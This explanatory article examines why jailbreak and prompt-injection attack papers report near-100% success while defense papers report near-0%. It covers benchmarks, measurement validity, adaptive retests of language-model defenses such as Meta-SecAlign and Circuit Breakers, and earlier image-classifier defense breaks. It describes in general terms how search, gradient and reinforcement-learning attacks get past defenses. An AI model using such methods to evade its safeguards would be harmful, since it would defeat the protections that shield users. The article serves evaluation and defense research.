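# When attack papers and defense papers both report near-perfect success: what contradictory results reveal about AI safety measurement

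## What attack papers and defense papers report

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. Attack papers describe ways to get past these safeguards, and defense papers describe ways to strengthen them. Both usually summarize their results with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack succeeds, as judged by whoever or whatever scores the answers. Attack papers often report rates near 100%, while defense papers often report rates near 0%, sometimes against the same kind of attack and on the same test. Similar splits have occurred in medicine, between drug trials funded by rival companies, and in psychology, between pooled small studies and large replications.

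Most of the AI papers deal with one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model complies with something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in a web page, email or document, and reading it makes the model act against the user's intent. Prompt injection is mainly a danger for AI agents, models that can use tools such as an email account on a person's behalf.

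Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, defended Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, against prompt injection by giving it extra training to ignore instructions in the material it reads. On AgentDojo, a widely used test for agents, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Three months later Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked the defended model on tasks from AgentDojo and succeeded 96% of the time. A revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* still gives the 1.9% figure, but it also cites the retest and says that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Both results stand, so readers need to know what each one measures to judge whether the defense works.

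### How an attack success rate comes about

A test begins with a list of harmful requests, which stand in for everything an attacker might want. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common lists hold only 100 to 500 requests, and that many papers use just part of a list, sometimes 40 or 50 requests, often without documenting how they were chosen. Samples this small leave a wide margin of error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Sampling error of that size can obscure the difference between two similar methods, but it is far too small to explain a gap between 2% and 96%.

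The attack then transforms each request. It may add a string of characters, translate the request or wrap it in a story. In a prompt injection, it supplies the text that goes into the email or web page. A static attack is fixed in advance and reused unchanged against each new defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test.

The transformed request goes to the target system, which is the model together with its settings and any defense around it. The settings can change the success rate considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several setups that a careful researcher might choose, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, it dropped to 47%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues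 (2024) found in *HarmBench* that how long an answer the tester lets the model produce could change the rate by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not standardized this length.

Attacks also differ in how many model runs and attempts they are allowed. With its default settings, the attack that Beyer and colleagues used runs the model about 256,000 times to prepare a single request. A competing method uses at most 60 responses from the target model. The number of tries allowed with the finished prompt ranges from one to hundreds.

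A judge then decides whether each answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model, and judges make errors and disagree with each other about the same answer. Last comes a rule for adding up. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the calculation is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ)

Here N is the number of requests, Pᵢ is one of them, τ is the attack's transformation, L is the target system, and J is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When each request is attempted many times, a paper may instead use a best-of-K rule, which counts a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure is normally the share of goals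 achieved, not the share of attacks that work. For example, an attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts on every request scores 100% under a best-of-50 rule.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an observed success rate is not a trait of the model alone. It depends jointly on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources it has. Changing any of the other factors can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

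### What the common benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a shared test that lets different teams work on the same material. Four of them recur throughout this literature.

AdvBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It was built to test GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request when added to it. Beyer and colleagues also use GCG in their experiment. Half of AdvBench consists of 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces a string exactly. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry one out, which a human may need to judge. GCG succeeded on 99 of the first 100 behaviors against Vicuna-7B, a small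 open model.

HarmBench followed in 2024, after Mazeika and colleagues had counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier attack papers. It contains 510 behaviors. Of these, 200 are plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 with an image. The benchmark fixes the length of the answers and supplies a trained classifier to judge most behaviors and a text-matching method to judge the copyright ones.

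*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller benchmark, with 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 45 come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. The benchmark pairs each behavior with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch defenses that refuse too much. It also includes a public archive of the attack prompts and the models' answers, so that others can check a claimed success.

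*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. It has four simulated workplaces (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks. Pairing those tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money moved or an email went out. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because planted text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

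Two papers that cite the same benchmark therefore share a set of requests and perhaps a judge, but not necessarily an attack. Chao and colleagues deliberately left attacks unstandardized because they expected a good attack to vary with the defense. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was not meant as a static benchmark with fixed attacks, and warned that it is very easy to build a defense that stops any one particular attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, used AgentDojo as intended, running the supplied attacks and then new ones developed with the UK AI Security Institute. A defense paper that runs only the supplied attacks can still truthfully report a result "on AgentDojo".

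### Reproducibility and construct validity

A result is reproducible if others get the same number by following the same procedure. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the property it is supposed to measure. The term comes from the social sciences, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, applies it to AI. If a test of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, whereas a score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

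A number can be reproducible without measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise. If one laboratory found the word in 3 answers out of 100, others using the same model, requests and settings could get the same result, but none of them would have learned anything about safety.

Published work has milder versions of the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack. Some of the requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were harmless. Anyone can rerun the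 requests and confirm the rates, but the rates partly reflect chatbots answering ordinary questions.

Low attack success rates can mislead in the same way. When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, to Llama-3.3-70B, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% of the time. But the model completed only 6.2% of users' tasks, compared with 59.8% with no defense. In training, the planted instruction had usually come at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo that was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. The 0% rate therefore came partly from the model doing nothing. Meta-SecAlign fixed this problem and is clearly the better defense, even though its attack success rate is higher.

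### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Both rest on a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a study produces, and the target quantity (or estimand), the true value it is meant to approximate. For an attack success rate, the target quantity is the probability that an attacker of a given kind, with goals of a given kind, gets an answer that is really harmful.

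Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities must be comparable. They illustrate it with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. That is a sensible comparison. Now suppose the trial had compared survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on standard care. Everyone alive at three years was also alive at two, so the shorter period would make the new drug look better even if it had no effect. Enrolling more patients would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. They found the equivalent problem in well-cited jailbreak papers. In one comparison, one method got credit for the best of 392 answers and its rival for a single answer.

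The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a sound measure of its target quantity. The requests must be ones that a model ought to refuse, and the judge must recognize harmful answers and err equally often on every system. Two studies can fail this condition even when they aim to measure the same quantity.

The Meta-SecAlign figures fail the first condition. The 1.9% estimates how often injected texts written in advance will hijack the agent, while the 96% estimates how often an attacker who can watch the system react and try up to 800 times will find a text that works. The retest used only 80 of AgentDojo's 629 cases, but that selection explains very little of the difference, because the benchmark's ready-made attack succeeded only 5% of the time on those 80 cases.

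### Why an attack result is a lower limit

Most readers of such papers want to know a third quantity, the system's vulnerability. In security this normally means the success rate, V, of the best attack available to an attacker within the threat model. No attack that fits the threat model can have a success rate above V, so a static test that finds 1% shows that V is at least 1%. If a later attack reaches 95%, then V is at least 95%, but this does not refute the first result.

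Zou and colleagues' data on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, show how the lower bound on a model's vulnerability rises as the attack improves. The model complied with 1.8% of their harmful requests when asked directly. Adding a short instruction about how to begin the answer raised this to 5.7%. Trying several GCG strings, and counting a success if any one worked, raised it to 86.6%. One of the researchers then spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed, and the model complied with nearly all of them. A test that stopped at the first step would have accurately reported 1.8% for a model that could be made to comply with almost every request. The revised Meta-SecAlign paper reports a similar gap on AlpacaFarm, another prompt-injection test. Static attacks succeeded against the defended 70B model in 0.5% of cases, while GCG, tuned against the model itself, succeeded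 in 47.1%.

Specialists have repeatedly warned that failing to break a system does not prove it is safe. Chao and colleagues note that replaying attacks developed on an undefended model against a defended one gives only a "lower bound" on the worst case. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defense robust; researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that when a red team, a group assigned to hunt for a system's weaknesses, finds no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

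A high success rate is a lower bound on V only if the successes are real, and a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can push the rate above the true value. The attacker in question must also be able to carry out the attack. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack software often fails to exclude inputs that no user could type into a chat window, such as the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. A success that relies on such inputs is little evidence that the public could break the system. The lower bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and it is subject to sampling error.

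A low success rate against a static attack is still informative. Kaur defends such tests on statistical grounds. If a procedure drew harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 independent requests would all come back clean less than 5% of the time, so a clean run is decent evidence that the rate under that procedure is below 1%. Many real attackers copy known tricks, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters they defeated can still block unsophisticated attempts. A company worried mostly about such attempts can therefore learn something from the 1.9%. The figure becomes misleading when an abstract, a product page or a reader treats the rate under one fixed attack as the vulnerability of the system.

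### Where a conflict can come from

The lower-limit argument explains how two opposed figures can both be right. It does not settle why a given pair of papers disagrees, and there are several candidates:

- The systems differ. The two teams may have tested different versions, settings or components under one name, in which case the gap should close once both attacks run on the same system.
- One attack is weak. The defense's authors may have used old attacks or given them little computing time, and a stronger attack on the unchanged system should then raise the rate.
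- The judges differ. If so, the rates should converge when a single judge scores both sets of answers.
- The counting differs. One paper may allow a single attempt and the other hundreds, and the same records should give either figure depending on the rule.
- The reporting is selective. Beyer and colleagues observe that most attack papers present their method at the setting that gives the highest success rate, and authors of defenses have the opposite incentive. This is hard to detect in any one paper and may only show across many.

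More than one of these can apply to the same pair. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger attack on Meta-SecAlign and allowed up to 800 attempts per case, so readers cannot tell from the two headline figures alone how much of the rise from 2% to 96% came from better attack texts rather than extra tries.

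## Image classifiers: defenses that failed when retested

The pattern first appeared in research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person would barely notice, but which the classifier puts in the wrong category. Most tests of defenses use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right no matter what change the attacker makes within that limit. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, but its robust accuracy is close to zero.

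Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The resulting figure is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, just as an attack success rate is only a lower limit on vulnerability.

Contradictory results are easier to diagnose for image classifiers than for language models because a label is either right or wrong, so judges cannot disagree about it. The three retests below also stayed within the limits each defense paper had set, and mostly used the original code or trained models, so when a retest produced a much lower figure, the main difference was the attack.

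### Nine defenses from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, one who knows everything about the classifier and the defense. Seven of the defenses relied on the same flaw. Their new attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part.

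One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros before the classifier sees it. Combined with extra training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues got the same 80% when they ran the original attack, and 30% when they ran their own. Another defense randomly resizes each image and adds a border. Its developers reported 32.8% and dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to 0%. A third, PixelDefend, uses a model of what normal images look like to clean each picture before it is classified. Its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9% in the retest.

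### Why the original tests found nothing

The usual attack is an automated search. It calculates the gradient, which shows for each color value whether raising or lowering it would push the classifier toward a mistake. It then takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back within the permitted limit if necessary, and repeats:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is its correct label, L measures how wrong the classifier is, α is the size of a step, and Proj pulls the image back within the allowed range. This method, projected gradient descent, takes little computation and is very effective. Nasr and colleagues, who retested language-model defenses in 2025, note that such searches break image defenses far better than any person could.

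The search works only if the gradient points in a useful direction, and the seven defenses disrupted the gradient in different ways. With thermometer encoding, a tiny change to a color value either leaves the code unchanged or makes it jump, so there is no slope to follow. Random resizing changes the gradient's direction each time. PixelDefend puts the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient can shrink to nothing or become enormous. The adversarial examples still existed, but the search could no longer find them, and the defenses' developers took its failure as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues named this effect "obfuscated gradients".

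The researchers designed attacks that recovered a usable direction for changing the image. When a defense contained a step with no gradient, they ran the real defense forward but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. When a defense used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

Training against a weak attack can also weaken the defense itself. Thermometer encoding with extra training scored 30% in the retest, while the same kind of training without the encoding scored 47%. The classifier with the encoding had trained on adversarial examples from the weak attack, so it never learned to handle strong ones.

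### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a search for attacks has failed. Most follow from the fact that an attacker with more knowledge, time or freedom can do everything a more limited attacker can, and so should succeed at least as often. If the stronger attacker does worse, the test did not use that attacker's best attack.

| Result | Why it is a contradiction |
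|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many | The longer attack could have stopped after one good step |
| An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier beats one who can | The second attacker could ignore the extra knowledge and copy the first |
| An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images | That attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another category |
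| Random changes find mistakes that the guided search misses | The mistakes lie within the permitted limit, where the guided search was looking |
| Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate | Every change that was possible under the lower limit is still possible |

The paper on thermometer encoding contained the second sign. It reported that a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images made on a different classifier, without any knowledge of the defended one, cut it to 67%. Readers could have seen from these results that robust accuracy was at most 67%, without running a new attack.

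### Thirteen defenses with tailored tests

Almost no defense papers tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas (twelve for images and one for speech recognition) and reported the results for every one. Their attacks defeated all thirteen. Twelve of the defense teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

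The k-Winners Take All defense passes on only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its designers meant this to make the gradient useless, and they reported 50.0% robust accuracy for their strongest version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many slightly different copies of each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

A defense based on error-correcting codes combines many classifiers, each trained on a different yes-or-no question. Its reported accuracy was 57%, but the retest found less than 5%. The defense's code had accidentally made the gradient unreliable, because it included operations that nearly cancel out mathematically but are distorted when computers round numbers. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to half the full brightness range can turn every picture into the same flat gray. A classifier must give all those gray squares the same label,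 so with ten equally common categories it can be right only about 10% of the time. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, which was a clue to the problem, but presented it as evidence that the gradient was sound.

Sometimes the original attack had stopped too soon. Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their mistakes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% by running for 250 steps, 7% by repeating the attack from different starting points, and 0% by adding a different type of attack. They needed no new technique for any of the thirteen defenses, and concluded that the problem was how researchers ran their tests.

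Some defenses kept part of their accuracy under attack when retested. Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same classifier scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defense had added almost nothing. Another defense used a separate detector for each category to reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that its authors had done everything right and expected it to hold. It still fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another, because the original attack had been weakened by targeting detectors that it did not need to fool. A test can therefore be too weak without any obvious warning sign.

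### One set of attacks for more than 50 models

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that a standard test could still be effective. Its test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Three of the attacks use gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it can still work when the gradients are useless.

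They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models with no random component, 48 scored lower than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. One defense for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 64.25% to 0%, and a CIFAR-10 defense fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Many others lost only a few points. The one model that did not score lower was within 0.03 points of its reported score. Because every model faced the same attacks, the results showed which defenses had slightly inflated scores and which barely worked.

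Relying on a single attack can also be misleading. On one CIFAR-10 model, an AutoAttack component that used the standard measure of error left accuracy at 89.48%. Another component, which ran a similar search with a different measure, reduced it to 0%. Croce and Hein explain that when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the standard measure can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

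### Certified defenses and the two-sided limit

However good an attack is, it can only lower the upper limit. A certified defense provides a lower limit, by proving for particular images that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. One way is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that all the permitted changes could produce. If the correct category still wins in the worst case, the image is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. An image without a proof may still be safe, because these calculations often overestimate what an attacker could do. For the same model, images and limit on changes, this gives:

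certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best known attack

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier with proofs that it would classify 93.32% of the test images correctly under any attack within a set limit. The attack in the original evaluation had left it at 96.38% accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. If the proofs are correct, the true figure is between 93.32% and 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test images, the original attack left 306 neither proven safe nor misclassified, and AutoAttack left 64.

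If someone reported an attack that lowered this classifier's accuracy to 92%, at least some images would have both a proof of safety and a successful attack. This would mean that the proof or the code that checked it contained a mistake, that the attack broke the rules, or that the two figures referred to different models, images or limits. It would not mean that the true value was somewhere in between. Comparing the results image by image is a stricter check than comparing the totals, because a single certified image with a valid attack reveals a mistake.

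Attacks remain the usual test of a defense because proofs often guarantee much less robustness than the defense actually has. In 2020, certified defenses also could not match the best uncertified ones on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes to the images were large.

### What survived

The main approach to survive all this is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). During training, an attack looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the classifier then learns to label the changed image correctly. In mathematical terms, training looks for network settings θ that solve

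min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

where δ is the permitted change and E is the average over the training images. Madry and colleagues reported about 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not get below that figure, and noted that the original authors had checked for every one of the warning signs. AutoAttack lowered it only to 44.04%. The claim was much more modest than the 80% for thermometer encoding, and it held up much better.

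Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, applied these lessons in a public leaderboard. Its organizers run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of relying on the reported figures. They exclude three types of classifier that gradient attacks handle badly: those with no usable gradient, those that behave randomly, and those that run their own search for every image. They also publish a separate column for the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

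RobustBench checks for one of the warning signs automatically. It warns that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Another network with the k-Winners defense prompted this rule. The k-Winners paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for this network, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

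MeanSparse, a 2024 method, shows why the extra column matters. It adds a step that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an already robust network. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have made it the best model on the leaderboard. The automatic warning had not gone off. An attack tailored to MeanSparse, using the smooth-approximation technique from 2018, then lowered its score to 73.10%. RobustBench now ranks it below the network it was meant to improve, which scores 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original network.

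### Where the field stands in 2025 and 2026

The leaderboard is still in use. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, identifies the models it tests by their RobustBench ranks. Corrections spread slowly, though. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with a score of 75.28%.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly, from about 44% for the 2017 model to 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% now. The best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when an attacker can change them slightly. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found that, under the most common type of limit on an attacker's changes, they were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. *Laundering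 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and does not protect well against types of change not used in training. It concludes that no existing defense satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and robustness to the range of attacks that matter in practice.

Retesting takes expert time, and AI agents may be able to take over some of it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. They gave agents the code of 75 defense implementations and counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level. The best agent broke 18 of the 24 versions that experts had rewritten to be easy to study, but the best agent on the 51 versions from real research code broke only 11. It often failed to get the code into a form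 that an attack could use, and it never found the right fix when a defense had obfuscated gradients. An ensemble of agents later broke 37% of the research-code versions.

Agents have also begun to test language-model defenses. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defenses and wrote attacks tailored to them, raising attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In 2026, the agents in *Claudini* devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones and also worked against Meta-SecAlign.

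## Twelve language-model defenses tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran a similar retest on twelve published language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of its members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the earlier retests of image classifiers. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses.

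The team picked defenses of four kinds:

- Prompting defenses add to the text that the model reads. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that discourages harmful answers.
- Training defenses change the model itself by training it on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it against prompt injections.
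- Filters are separate models that check text and block anything suspicious. The team tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, planted text probably caused them.

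The original papers had used different tests. Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's procedure and added some benchmarks. They used HarmBench for the two jailbreak defenses, AgentDojo for eight of the ten prompt-injection defenses, and other tests for StruQ and Data Sentinel.

In all their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the system responded, with up to 800 queries per case. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the model that writes the attacks is trained on what worked, over 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but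 did not know whether a defense was in place.

### Results of the retest

The table compares nine of the defenses. The earlier rates for Circuit Breakers and Meta-SecAlign come from those defenses' own papers. Nasr and colleagues measured the earlier rates for the other seven themselves by running AgentDojo's ready-made attack.

| Defense | Benchmark | Original or static rate | Retested rate |
|---|---|---|---|
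| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 4% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 3.8% (Llama-3), 9.8% (Mistral) | 100% |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

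The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ. In Data Sentinel's test, the attacker has to make the model do a different task from the one it was given, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text is positive or negative, without setting off the secret-key check. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

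The defense named in the table contributes little to some of the low static rates. The team measured the 1% rate for Spotlighting on the Meta-SecAlign model, which already resisted the ready-made attack 95% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model without Meta-SecAlign's training, Spotlighting had almost no benefit even in the static test, lowering the same attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

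PIGuard resisted the search attack best, but it also blocked a lot of harmless text. With this filter in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter that raises so many false alarms will stop some attacks too, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still do so if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

### Circuit Breakers in three tests

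Circuit Breakers is a useful case because three teams tested it on the same benchmark. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense meant to work against any attack. As a language model writes, its network produces long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The defense trains the model so that patterns in these numbers that normally lead to a harmful answer turn into unrelated ones, and the answer breaks off or becomes incoherent. This should happen regardless of how the attacker got the model to start answering.

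They used HarmBench to test nine kinds of attack, along with plain requests. Averaged over all ten, the success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. HarmBench's classifier labeled the answers, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They limited their claim to conversations with a single exchange.

One of the nine was an embedding attack. A user can only type words, which the model converts into numbers, but an embedding attacker sets those numbers directly, without limit. It succeeded only 9.6% of the time against the defended Llama-3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) called this result suspicious, because failure by an unlimited attacker is one of the warning signs known from the image-classifier tests.

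A month after the original paper, they reran the test with the same released models, evaluation script and judge, and changed only the attack. A different way of updating the numbers and a different starting point raised the success rate to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. They then collected 20 answers during each search and counted a success if any was harmful, which brought both rates to 100%. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from a better search and half from scoring more answers. Errors by the judge can't explain the increase, because a manual check found only one mistake among 20 answers it had marked as harmful and three among 20 it had marked as harmless.

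This second test undermined the claim about embedding attacks, but it showed little about what an ordinary user could do. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for models that companies keep on their own servers. These attacks matter mainly for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The low success rates reported for attacks written in ordinary text, such as 2.5% for GCG on Llama-3, were still unchallenged.

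Fifteen months later, Nasr and colleagues challenged them with a reinforcement-learning attack that could change only the text of the prompt. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They gave the attacking model the methods section of the Circuit Breakers paper and let it practice on the defended system. They don't say which of the defended models they attacked, and their test, like the second one, combined a better attack with many more attempts. But the defense and the benchmark had not changed since 2024, so the original 3.8% mostly reflected which attacks the Circuit Breakers paper had used and how much effort had gone into them.

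*Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 paper on defenses that use a model's internal signals, counts the second test among the results that "define the bar" for new defenses of this type.

### Why reused attacks give low rates

The attacks in a published list each worked against some model when the list came out, but developers have since had a chance to train newer models against them or block their exact wording. In the retest, AgentDojo's ready-made attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even without a defense. Any defense added to that model, including one that did nothing, would also have shown a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

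Defense developers also use known attacks to build their defenses. They train filters on collections of past injections, and Zou, Phan and colleagues chose the settings for Circuit Breakers using static attacks from HarmBench's validation set. A test with similar attacks then mostly shows whether the defense recognizes attacks like those used to build it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the usual defenses against prompt injection learn what an injection looks like. An attacker can therefore evade them by wording the same goal differently.

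Some defense teams, including the developers of Data Sentinel, had run automated searches such as GCG instead of relying on old lists. Nasr and colleagues object that such searches are usually run with little computing time and without adjustment to the defense under attack.

He and colleagues independently retested seven of the same defenses on AgentDojo with two small open models. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Both increases are much smaller than in the first retest, and they may still be overstated, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, while the static ones ran on 420. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often in both retests, but the size of the gap depends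 on the attack, the model and the choice of cases.

He and colleagues also propose their own defense, with average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on their two models. They tested it with six adaptive attacks, a much harder test than a reused list, but the figures again come from the team that built the defense.

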